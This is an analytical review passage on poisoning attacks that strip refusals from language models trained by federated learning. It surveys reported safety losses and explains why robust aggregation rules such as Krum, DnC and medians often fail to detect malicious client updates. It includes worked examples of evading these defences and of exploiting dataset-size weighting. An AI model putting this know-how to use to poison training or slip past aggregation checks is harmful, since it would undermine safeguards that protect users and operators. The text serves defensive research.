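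Variety among honest clients helps every attacker, because the server can't assume that an unusual update is malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues gave all clients similar data and could separate out the attackers by examining the parameters for the source class, even when only 2% of clients were malicious. By contrast, Jebreel and colleagues gave each client images of a single handwritten digit. Attackers who relabelled sevens as ones then sent updates close to those of honest clients who held ones.

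Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated learning is meant to use varied data, so the server should accept updates that differ considerably from the global model. *FedLNS* (2026) notes that variation among honest updates can hide malicious ones in federated language models too.

The two kinds of attack also harm different people. If a flipped label makes a bank's model miss fraud, the bank loses money and has a reason to investigate. A backdoor in a classifier can harm users who never learn of the trigger, as when a car mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign. After a safety attack on a language model, the person who receives a harmful answer may have wanted it, and the victims may be people who never used the model. The operator is then less likely to learn of the problem from complaints.

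### The request takes the place of a trigger

*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) describes a backdoor as label flipping that applies only to inputs with a particular pattern. The attacker keeps the correct labels on its other examples, so its updates look more like honest ones than an ordinary label flipper's do. A safety attack can similarly be described as replacing refusals with answers for a whole class of inputs, harmful requests. The request itself triggers the bad behaviour, so the attacker needs no secret phrase, and anyone who makes such a request may get a harmful answer.

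Harmful requests may be rare in the honest clients' data, which affects how long the damage lasts. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the model recovered when the attackers stopped after 75 of 200 rounds, because the honest clients kept training it on correctly labelled examples of the source class. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor for green cars faded faster than the one for cars in front of striped walls. They suggest that green cars were closer to the honest clients' data, so those clients' updates overwrote the backdoor. By the same reasoning, a safety attack should last longer when honest clients have fewer refusals in their data.

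The lack of a trigger also makes the attack easier to expose. The server can test the global model on a standard set of harmful requests without seeing any client's data. A backdoored model would pass such a test unless the tester happened to include the trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers to try all of them.

A poor result on a safety test doesn't prove that there was an attack or identify the attacker. The WildChat model was fairly unsafe even without attackers, so a server that starts from a pretrained model would find it hard to tell an attack from honest data with few refusals. A good result doesn't prove the model is safe either, because an attacker can combine the two methods and train the model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger is present. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a chatbot that refuses one harmful request and then answers a second in the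 same conversation. A test that starts a new conversation for each request would miss this.

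## How much safety is lost, and what does it depend on?

When 30% of clients are malicious and the server has no defence, the trained model can lose most of the safety it would otherwise have had. In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, the attack cut the MD-Judge safety rate from 43–66% to 6–26%. The loss depends on the starting model, the share of clients that are malicious, the honest clients' data and which parameters the clients train.

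### Attacks on a pretrained model

The main experiments of Ye and colleagues start from the pretrained Llama2-7B, with three malicious clients among ten. The table compares attacks that used BeaverTails with attacks that used generated data, measured on AdvBench:

| Honest clients' data | Attackers' data | Safety rate, string matching | Safety rate, MD-Judge | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
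| LMSYS-Chat | No attack | 82.88% | 66.15% | −1.72 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81% | 25.96% | −2.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 43.27% | 11.35% | −3.62 |
| WildChat | No attack | 79.04% | 43.27% | −1.63 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65% | 12.31% | −2.73 |
| WildChat | Generated | 30.58% | 5.78% | −3.03 |
| Half LMSYS-Chat, half CodeAlpaca | No attack | 60.00% | 42.12% | −2.15 |
| Half LMSYS-Chat, half CodeAlpaca | Generated | 35.19% | 7.50% | −3.77 |

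In the worst case, MD-Judge rated 30 of the 520 answers as safe, compared with 225 without the attack. All three measures fell under every attack, so the choice of judge affects only the size of the measured loss. Helpfulness changed little.

Poisoning with generated data reduced safety more than poisoning with BeaverTails data. Bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the difference, because MD-Judge's prior exposure to BeaverTails should make the BeaverTails attack look more damaging.

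Ye and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack can reduce the safety rate by 70%, but they don't say there whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. The largest fall in their tables is 54.8 percentage points, with LMSYS-Chat and generated data. The 70% may be a relative figure, since the four attacks on LMSYS-Chat and WildChat removed between 61% and 87% of the original MD-Judge rate.

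The unattacked models already had low safety scores, which limits how far an attack could lower them. The WildChat model, for example, could lose at most 43 points under MD-Judge. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a much safer federation, in which each client held 500 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca, including 15 (3%) for safety training. Without an attack, the model scored 95 on MD-Judge. The starting models may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that the low scores in the table come from the clients' data and not from federated training itself.

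Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails on Mistral-7B, which was safer and more helpful than Llama2-7B without an attack but lost more safety when attacked. Its safety rate under string matching fell from 89.81% to 45.77%, a loss of 44 percentage points, compared with 33 for Llama2-7B. They report no MD-Judge figures for Mistral-7B.

### Attacks on a chat model

In November 2024, Li, Ngai and colleagues attacked federations that started from four aligned chat models. All fifteen clients took part in every round, and zero, one or five were malicious. In most LoRA runs, the attack success rate rose from below 4% before training to more than 70% by round 20. The researchers describe substantial rises with one attacker as well as with five, although a single attacker supplies only a fifteenth of each average.

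Their clients also took 50 training steps per round, compared with ten for those of Ye and colleagues, and used a learning rate 20 times as high. Both studies used the AdamW optimiser, with which the learning rate largely determines the size of each step. We therefore can't tell from these two sets of results whether removing existing alignment is easier than preventing a model from learning it.

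Li, Ngai and colleagues compared LoRA with two methods that train even fewer parameters. The first, called (IA)³, multiplies each component of certain internal activations by a learned factor. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$ in an attention layer, the output becomes

$$h = l \odot (Wx)$$

where $l$ is the learned vector of factors and $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. The second method, LayerNorm tuning, trains only the scaling factors that a model already has in its normalisation layers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, (IA)³ trained 0.6 million parameters and LayerNorm tuning 0.3 million, compared with LoRA's 40.0 million.

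With the two smaller methods, the attack success rate was typically between 40% and 60%. A server that chose one of them would gain some safety but might lose the benefit of the training, because only LoRA consistently improved accuracy on medical questions when all clients were honest. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of parameters. Still, an attack that changes only 0.004% of a model's parameters can make it answer many harmful requests.

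The loss of safety depended heavily on the honest clients' data. In a further experiment on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, three attackers joined 12 honest clients for 20 rounds of LoRA training with plain averaging. JailbreakBench in the table is a second set of harmful requests.

| Honest clients' data | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Accuracy, medicine | Accuracy, mathematics |
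|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 1.3% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Medical exam questions | 83.5% | 86.0% | 64.5% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 49.5% | 36.1% | 26.2% | 83.5% |
| Six clients with each | 77.5% | 77.4% | 59.5% | 82.8% |

In every case, the model improved at the task its honest clients were training it on. In the mixed federation, it improved at both medicine and mathematics, so a server operator who tested only those tasks would have thought the training had succeeded, even though the model answered more than three quarters of the harmful requests.

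The attack success rate may be lower with mathematics problems because step-by-step solutions interfere more with the attackers' updates than short exam answers do. Another possibility is that the model became worse at everything except mathematics, since it lost more than half of its accuracy in medicine. A less capable model gives fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

### What harmless training does on its own

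Harmless training can also weaken a chat model's refusals, so researchers who compare the attacked model with the model before training may blame the attackers for damage that honest clients caused. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews such findings, starting with 2023 work by Qi and colleagues. For example, Lyu and colleagues weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on school mathematics problems, and He and colleagues found that the most damaging harmless examples often contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

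More recent research looks for the causes of this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed causes besides the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found. Safety may depend on a small set of parameters that training easily disturbs. Models may also be elastic, meaning that they quickly return to what they learned in pretraining because it used much more data than alignment did. Other researchers point to the similarity between the new data and the data used for alignment.

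Fine-tuning meant to improve safety can reduce it. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tuned three instruct models on 5,000 answers that BeaverTails labels as safe. They used a classifier to measure the share of 700 harmful requests that received a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, this share fell from 43.0% to 35.0% for Qwen-3.5-4B, but rose from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was a probability of only 0.4, so the changes are more informative than the absolute percentages.

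In the federated medical experiment on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, the honest clients probably caused very little of the damage to safety. When Li, Ngai and colleagues replaced plain averaging with either of two rules that blocked the attack, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 83.5% to at most 1.0%. The same medical training without effective attackers therefore left the model about as safe as before. When the clients trained on mathematics problems, the better of these rules reduced the rate from 49.5% to 3.0%.

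Honest data could cause more of the safety loss in a federation that trains on other tasks. For example, training on dialogue summaries alone brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to an attack success rate of 23.4%. If attackers in a federation with such data raised the rate to 80%, they might be responsible for only about 57 of those 80 percentage points.

For a pretrained model, comparison with an unattacked federation avoids this problem, but the studies replace honest clients with malicious ones, so the attacked model is also trained on fewer honest refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* gives some evidence that this reduces safety. Its attackers trained the model to refuse requests on a chosen topic, yet general safety tended to fall when they made up 20% of clients. The researchers attribute this to the smaller proportion of safety data. The measured effect of a safety attack therefore includes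 the effect of losing honest clients, though this part is probably small because the honest data contains so few refusals.

### How the loss grows with the share of attackers

Ye and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients from one to four in a ten-client federation with WildChat and BeaverTails, and found that the first two caused most of the safety loss. The safety rate under string matching fell from 79.04% without attackers to 54.81% with one and 36.15% with two. It was 38.65% with three and 34.04% with four.

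The 2.5-point rise between two and three attackers is probably chance. *Safe-FedLLM*, published by Tao, Tian and colleagues in January 2026, provides a rough measure of chance variation. It reports two sets of results for federations without attackers, one beside each type of attack data. These should be equivalent because nobody uses the attack data, but the Llama3.1-8B results for WildChat also differ by 2.5 points, at 84.81% in one set and 82.31% in the other, both by string matching. Attacked runs probably vary more, since the damage also depends on when the server selects the attackers.

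Tao and colleagues kept most of the federation layout of Ye and colleagues, but used newer models and trained smaller LoRA matrices of rank 8 instead of 32. They tested malicious shares of up to 50%. Their safety rates under MD-Judge are:

| Model | Honest and attack data | No attackers | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77% | 20.77% | 14.81% | 7.31% | 7.69% |
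| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat, generated | 75.77% | 15.96% | 12.31% | 10.77% | 6.54% |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85% | 10.58% | 7.88% | 6.54% | 5.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat, generated | 52.69% | 6.54% | 5.77% | 5.96% | 4.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 96.15% | 66.92% | 44.23% | 39.81% | 24.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, generated | 96.73% | 49.81% | 31.35% | 19.04% | 13.65% |
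| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat, BeaverTails | 95.00% | 51.92% | 37.69% | 23.46% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat, generated | 95.77% | 32.31% | 26.35% | 25.58% | 15.38% |

With 20% of clients malicious, Llama3.1-8B lost between 73% and 88% of its original safety rate. When three of ten clients are drawn at random each round, two attackers should outnumber the honest client in only 6.7% of rounds, and neither should take part in 46.7%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on malicious clients having a majority in a round. More attackers could reduce safety little further, because the safety rate was already close to zero.

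Qwen2.5-7B lost safety more gradually. It lost between 30% and 66% of its original safety rate when 20% of clients were malicious, and between 75% and 86% when 50% were. Both models remained about as helpful as before. For Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the first-turn MT-Bench score was 5.14 without attackers and 5.17 when half the clients were malicious.

The two models may differ in how much they had already learned about refusing. Tao and colleagues call them Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, names usually used for the pretrained versions, but don't say whether they used those or the instruct versions. Llama3.1-8B behaved like a pretrained model. Its safety without attackers depended heavily on the clients' data, and its helpfulness score with LMSYS-Chat was below three out of ten. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was about 96% safe with either dataset, so it had probably learned most of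 its refusals before the federation began. Tao and colleagues don't report its safety before the first round, which would show whether it had.

If this explanation is right, earlier safety training slows the attack but does not stop it. The chat models tested by Li, Ngai and colleagues lost their safety at smaller malicious shares than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the clients in those tests also trained with far larger steps.

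### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

A large federation would be easier to poison if a fixed number of bad examples were enough, however much honest data surrounded them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found something like this in ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. The researchers pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made each model produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work.

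In a second experiment, closer to the safety attack, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger followed the request. Varying the amount of harmless data had little effect on how often the backdoor worked, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

To see whether this applies to a federation, consider how a poisoned example affects ordinary training. In one pass through the data, it contributes once to one training step. More clean data adds more steps elsewhere but doesn't make that contribution smaller. In a federation, the server averages the updates, so more honest clients reduce the weight of each malicious one. If $a$ of $K$ clients are malicious, all datasets have the same size and the server selects clients at random, the attackers' total expected weight over $T$ rounds is

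$$T \cdot \frac{a}{K}$$

Over 100 rounds, three attackers among ten clients have the equivalent of 30 rounds in which the new global model comes from attackers alone. With three attackers among 100 clients, this falls to three rounds, and the server would need to train for 1,000 rounds to bring it back to 30. So the share of attackers matters if the number of rounds is fixed, but if the server trains longer because it has more clients, the number of attackers matters, as in ordinary training.

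The experiments of Ye and colleagues with larger federations fit the first half of this reasoning. They kept 30% of clients malicious and increased the total to 50 and then 100:

| Clients | Malicious clients | MD-Judge safety rate, no attack | MD-Judge safety rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 55.96% | 11.35% |
| 100 | 30 | 54.62% | 9.42% |

The attacked models were about as unsafe as those in ten-client federations, even with five and ten times as many attackers. The formula predicts this if the number of rounds stayed at 100. Keeping three attackers and adding honest clients would be a more revealing experiment, but none of the three federated studies did this.

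The result of Souly, Rando and colleagues also depends on the trigger. Their clean data contained as many refusals as there were poisoned examples, but those refusals were for requests without the trigger, so a model could learn both behaviours. A safety attack has no trigger to separate the two behaviours, so extra honest data should protect the model much more if it contains refusals. The results with programming tasks are consistent with this. When half of each honest client's conversations were replaced with code, the MD-Judge safety rate under attack with generated data fell from 11.35% to 7.50%.

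The number of distinct harmful examples may matter less than how often a client trains on them. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that packing more examples into each batch spreads them over fewer steps. An attacker in a federation can take many such steps with little data by training on the same examples again in later rounds.

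A larger dataset could help an attacker in another way, because FedAvg weights updates by dataset size. If an attacker generated 1,500 examples and the two honest clients in its round had 500 each, its update would count for 60% of the average, instead of a third if all three datasets were the same size.

Entesari and Fazlyab measured how damage grows with the amount of poison in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B on safe answers, then on 1,000 examples that mixed harmful pairs with film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The share of harmful answers on their test was 35.0% before the second round of training. It rose to 42.5% with 50 harmful pairs, 43.7% with 100, 51.6% with 250 and 54.6% with 500. As in the federated results, the first harmful pairs did the most damage per pair. But the dataset always had 1,000 examples, so the number and share of harmful pairs rose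 together and their effects can't be separated. The first increase may also include damage from the reviews themselves, since no run used reviews alone.

### Does the damage last after the attackers leave?

The damage can persist after malicious clients leave and honest clients continue training. Li, Ngai and colleagues ran federations of nine honest clients, which held medical exam questions, and three malicious clients, which took part only in the first five rounds. After those rounds, the attack success rate was as high as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. The rates did not change significantly when the honest clients trained alone for about five more rounds. They fell below 10% only after the researchers replaced all nine honest clients with three that held safety data.

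These clients trained on medical exam questions, which contain no refusals, so unlike the honest clients in the label-flipping experiments, they had no data that could restore the lost behaviour.

Five rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow recovery. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into training. In the federated experiment, each honest client took only about 250 steps after the attackers left. We also don't know how quickly a model would recover if its honest clients' ordinary data included some refusals, as the data from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat presumably does.

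## Why do robust aggregation rules often miss the attackers?

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest, but a safety attacker's update may differ no more than an honest client's. Ye and colleagues tested six such rules in their main experiments and found little benefit. In other experiments, some of the same rules blocked the attack or restored part of the lost safety, though *FedDetox* (2026) repeats the finding of little benefit as a general fact.

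### What the rules guarantee

A client that can send any update controls the result of plain averaging. Suppose three clients have equal weight, the two honest ones send 2 and 4 for some parameter, and the attacker wants the average to be −10. It sends −36, because (2 + 4 − 36)/3 = −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of any fixed weighted sum of the updates. In their model, such a client is called Byzantine, and it also knows every other client's update and can cooperate with other attackers.

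A safety attacker is much weaker, since it sends whatever ordinary training on its data produces. We might expect a rule that withstands Byzantine clients to cope with it easily. But these rules don't promise to exclude the attacker. They promise that the combined update stays useful for the honest clients' task. If $F$ is the gradient that the server ends up with and $g$ is the true gradient of the honest clients' loss, the main condition of Blanchard and colleagues is

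$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\geq\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees. In words, $F$ must on average point roughly the same way as $g$, so that training still lowers the honest loss. When the honest data contains few refusals, $g$ depends mostly on ordinary answers. An update can then satisfy the condition and still make refusals less likely.

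### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and keeps the middle one, which would be 2 in the example above. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both need an honest majority whose values lie close together. If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median lies between two honest values.

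Using the median of the clients' values for each parameter instead of the mean limits the effect of extreme values but does little against a small shift that all the attackers share. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious and the honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attackers' values have the same spread but average 10$\sigma$ lower, they move the mean by 2$\sigma$ and the median by only 0.32$\sigma$. If they average 0.5$\sigma$ lower, they move both by about 0.1$\sigma$, so the median gives no protection, and such shifts add up over many rounds.

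Two related rules have a similar weakness. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Residual-based reweighting (Residual) fits a line through the sorted values of each parameter and gives less weight to clients whose values lie far from the line.

### Krum, worked through

Krum selects one client's update and discards the others. The server first decides how many attackers $f$ it wants to tolerate among $n$ updates, then gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

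$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. It keeps the update with the lowest score. Ignoring the more distant updates matters because several attackers could otherwise send extreme values to shift the centre of all the updates, while another attacker places its own update there.

An invented example has five updates with two parameters each and $f = 1$, so each update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest updates. The first parameter measures progress on ordinary tasks, and the second measures how much the update strengthens refusal. Clients A and B have some refusals in their data, C has none, and D trains on code that slightly weakens refusal.

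| Client | Update | Score, distant attacker | Score, attacker inside the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | 50 | 38 |
| B | (8, 2) | 40 | 38 |
| C | (4, 0) | 21 | 10 |
| D | (6, −2) | 28 | 10 |
| Attacker | (5, −20) or (5, −1) | 726 | 4 |

When the attacker sends the update (5, −20), the update's squared distances to D and C are 325 and 401, which give it by far the worst score. Krum selects C's update, and refusal doesn't change. Plain averaging would have lowered refusal by 3.4.

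When the attacker sends (5, −1), its update lies halfway between those of C and D, at a squared distance of 2 from each. This gives it the best score, so Krum selects it. The combined update then has a refusal value of −1, whereas the plain average would have been +0.4. Here the defence does more harm than no defence, because it discards the updates from the two clients that hold refusals.

The guarantee applies only when the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with a small spread, so the example doesn't contradict it. For five updates, one of them from an attacker, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance of honest updates from their average to be less than 24% of the length of that average. In the example it is about 58%. For 15 updates, three of them from attackers, the limit falls to 13%. Clients that train on different tasks are unlikely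 to meet this requirement.

### Rules that look for directions or groups

DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for the direction in which the updates vary most:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters and subtracts the average update from each client's update.
2. It finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, using singular value decomposition.
3. It scores each client by $\langle \Delta_i - \bar\Delta,\, v\rangle^2$, the squared distance from the average along $v$.
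4. It removes the clients with the highest scores and averages the rest, usually after repeating the first three steps with other subsets.

Robust aggregation works if the attack causes more variation than anything else does. The server must also decide how many clients to remove, but Ye and colleagues note that the number of attackers may be unknown.

FoolsGold is designed to stop a single attacker who controls several clients and trains them all towards the same goal. The server adds up each client's updates over past rounds, compares the sums by cosine similarity, and gives less weight to clients whose sums are nearly identical. The rule needs honest clients to have varied data, whereas Krum needs their updates to be alike. FoolsGold doesn't protect against an attacker who controls only one client, because no other client sends similar updates.

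Clipped clustering shortens unusually long updates to a typical length, sorts the updates into two groups by direction, and averages the larger group. FLAME also groups updates by direction and limits their length, then adds a little random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. Both methods depend on the honest clients' updates forming one large group that excludes the attackers' updates.

### Do malicious updates stand out?

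Ye and colleagues looked for such groups in a federation of six honest and four malicious clients. Two honest clients held each of three conversation or instruction datasets. Two malicious clients held BeaverTails, and the other two held generated data. In round 100, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and found no distinct clusters. Krum, FoolsGold, DnC and Residual all gave some weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

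The test was hard for Krum, whose guarantee for four attackers requires at least 11 updates, because there were only ten clients. The researchers also seem to have used a version of Krum that keeps several updates, since the original would have given zero weight to nine of the clients. Round 100 was the last round, when the learning rate was lowest, so earlier updates may have looked different.

An effective attack can leave the similarities between updates almost unchanged. Suppose every update has length 1. A direction shared by all clients accounts for 30% of its squared length, and refusal accounts for 2%, with opposite signs for honest and malicious clients. The rest is specific to each client and unrelated to the others. The cosine similarity is then 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 between two honest clients and 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 between an honest client and an attacker. If two honest clients also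 share a topic that accounts for another 20%, their similarity is 0.52. A server that sorted these updates by similarity would therefore separate clients by topic much more readily than it would separate attackers from honest clients.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao and colleagues plotted only the changes to the LoRA $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, and the honest and malicious updates formed separate groups. However, they used linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels for the honest and malicious updates to find the directions that best separate them. The plot shows that this part of the update contains a difference that a detector trained on labelled examples might learn. Aggregation rules have no labels, so they can find this difference only if it is larger than the other differences between updates.

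### Results on a pretrained model

The next table gives the MD-Judge safety rates from Ye and colleagues' main experiments, in which three of ten clients are malicious. Each column heading lists the honest data first, then the attackers' data.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, FedAvg | 66.15% | 66.15% | 43.27% | 43.27% |
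| FedAvg | 25.96% | 11.35% | 12.31% | 5.78% |
| Median | 23.85% | 13.65% | 10.58% | 10.19% |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35% | 9.62% | 14.04% | 5.96% |
| Krum | 27.88% | 16.73% | 9.42% | 7.89% |
| DnC | 25.38% | 12.12% | 7.12% | 9.04% |
| FoolsGold | 25.00% | 12.12% | 10.96% | 6.35% |
| Residual | 23.65% | 10.19% | 10.77% | 6.15% |

The rules raised the safety rate in 13 of the 24 comparisons with FedAvg and lowered it in 11, about what we would expect if they had no effect. The largest gain was 5.4 percentage points, for Krum with LMSYS-Chat and generated data. Even without attackers, the MD-Judge rates for the six rules on WildChat ranged from 40.00% to 46.15%, so differences of a few points mean little.

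The tables in Ye and colleagues' paper show larger gains from existing defences than the "at most 4% absolute improvement" stated in the abstract. With WildChat and generated data, DnC raised the safety rate measured by string matching from 30.58% to 45.58%, a gain of 15 points. The gain measured by MD-Judge in the same experiment was only 3.3 points, so most of the additional answers with refusal phrases were probably still unsafe. But Krum's gain under MD-Judge was 5.4 points, which is also above the stated maximum.

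The gains were larger in one test with fewer attackers. These are string-matching rates for WildChat and BeaverTails:

| Malicious clients | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.81% | 47.69% | 47.88% |
| 20% | 36.15% | 53.08% | 56.73% |
| 30% | 38.65% | 40.00% | 41.15% |
| 40% | 34.04% | 36.92% | 34.23% |

With 20% attackers, DnC improved safety by almost 21 points and Krum by almost 17. With 10%, both left the model about seven points less safe than plain averaging. Under either rule, the model was safer with two attackers than with one, which is hard to explain except by chance. The 21-point gain may therefore be partly luck, but it is too large to be consistent with the claim that these rules never help.

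The pattern was similar in other settings. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, DnC raised the MD-Judge rate from 9.42% to 15.19%. On Mistral-7B, Krum raised the string-matching rate from 45.77% to 54.04%, still far below the 89.81% without an attack.

### Three updates per round are too few

The server in these main experiments receives only three updates per round, but Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, or at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. With $n = 3$ and $f = 1$, each update has $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ neighbours, so every score is zero and the original rule breaks the tie by choosing the client with the smallest identifier. With three updates, the guarantee holds only for $f = 0$, but about 71% of rounds include an attacker. This is an inference from Krum's definition, not a finding of either study. The experimental details in the appendix by Ye and colleagues don't give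 the value of $f$.

Later versions of Krum have weaker requirements. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses one that ignores the $f$ furthest updates instead of $f + 1$, so it can formally tolerate one attacker among three. Its error bound is

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right) = 6\left(1 + \frac{1}{3-2}\right) = 12$$

The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average can therefore be up to 12 times the average squared distance between the honest updates and that average. An attacker near the honest updates stays well within that limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) provides a guarantee for a version of Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. That guarantee also requires fewer than half of the updates to be malicious, but attackers form a majority in about 18% of rounds.

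Small rounds would limit even a perfect detector. Suppose the server could always recognise an attacker but removed only one update per round. It would eliminate the attack in every round with a single attacker. In a round with two attackers, one would remain and count for half of the average, and in a round with three, only attackers would remain. The attackers' average weight would be

$$\frac{21}{120}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{120}\cdot 1 \approx 9.6\%$$

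instead of 30%. That is about the weight of a lone attacker among ten clients under plain averaging, which was still enough to make the model much less safe.

With only three updates, the standard trimmed mean also has just two possible forms. If the server trims nothing, it is the plain average, and if the server trims one value at each end, it is the median. It must therefore be the same rule as either FedAvg or the median in the first results table. Its MD-Judge rates differ from FedAvg's by up to 1.7 points and from the median's by up to 4.2 points, so one of these differences is due to chance alone.

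### Similar and mixed honest data

Li, Ngai and colleagues tested four rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. All 15 clients took part in every round and only three were malicious, so small rounds can't explain the failures they found. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench after 20 rounds, where lower is better.

| Rule | Medical exam questions | Mathematics problems | Six clients with each |
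|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| Clipped clustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Neither kind of median helped much, even though four fifths of the clients were honest. This fits the earlier calculation for an attack that shifts many parameters slightly.

When all honest clients held medical questions, DnC and clipped clustering blocked the attack almost completely, and attack success rates on JailbreakBench were below 2%. The final models were about as accurate on medical questions as the model trained with plain averaging, so the rules had kept enough honest updates for the model to learn the task. These results are the clearest evidence that a server can sometimes identify safety attackers from their updates alone.

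Every rule failed when half the honest clients held medical questions and half held mathematics problems. DnC probably detected the difference between the two subjects instead of the attack. Its model scored 52.0% in medicine, compared with 59.5% under plain averaging and 56.9% before training, which suggests the server often removed medical clients. If the server removes honest clients, the attackers make up a larger share of those that remain.

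Clipped clustering could fail in a similar way. If it separates the updates by subject and groups the three attackers with one subject, the larger group has nine clients, and keeping only that group raises the attackers' share of the average from 20% to 33%. But the resulting model improved in both subjects, so the server can't have discarded the same subject's updates in every round. Li, Ngai and colleagues don't report which updates it kept.

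One proposed explanation for both rules' failures is highly varied data, but this doesn't account for DnC's result when the honest clients trained only on mathematics. Those clients all drew their examples at random from one dataset, yet the attack success rate was 85.5%, which is 36 percentage points higher than with no defence. Step-by-step solutions may vary so much between clients that DnC removed honest updates, but this is a guess. The result does show that similar honest data isn't enough for DnC to work, and that a rule that removes the wrong clients can make an attack much more successful.

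### Why the rules helped one model and not another

Tao and colleagues went back to ten clients, three of them malicious, with three drawn per round. They tested seven rules, including LASA, a recent method that filters each layer of the model separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, several rules raised the MD-Judge safety rate considerably:

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
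|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, FedAvg | 96.15% | 96.73% | 95.00% | 95.77% |
| FedAvg | 44.23% | 31.35% | 37.69% | 26.35% |
| Trimmed mean | 43.46% | 48.85% | 43.65% | 30.38% |
| Multi-Krum | 59.04% | 60.58% | 60.96% | 56.15% |
| DnC | 67.12% | 63.27% | 64.62% | 60.58% |
| FoolsGold | 60.96% | 23.85% | 57.88% | 40.77% |
| Residual | 45.00% | 30.77% | 41.15% | 22.88% |
| FLAME | 61.15% | 69.23% | 62.31% | 62.31% |
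| LASA | 49.81% | 50.77% | 46.73% | 27.69% |

DnC, FLAME and Multi-Krum improved safety in every setting, with DnC recovering 44% to 49% of what was lost. These gains are too large and consistent to be chance, so a rule can work with three updates per round even where Krum's original guarantee doesn't apply. Still, about a third of the answers remained unsafe under the best rules. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, DnC also lowered the first-turn MT-Bench score from 5.15 to 4.58.

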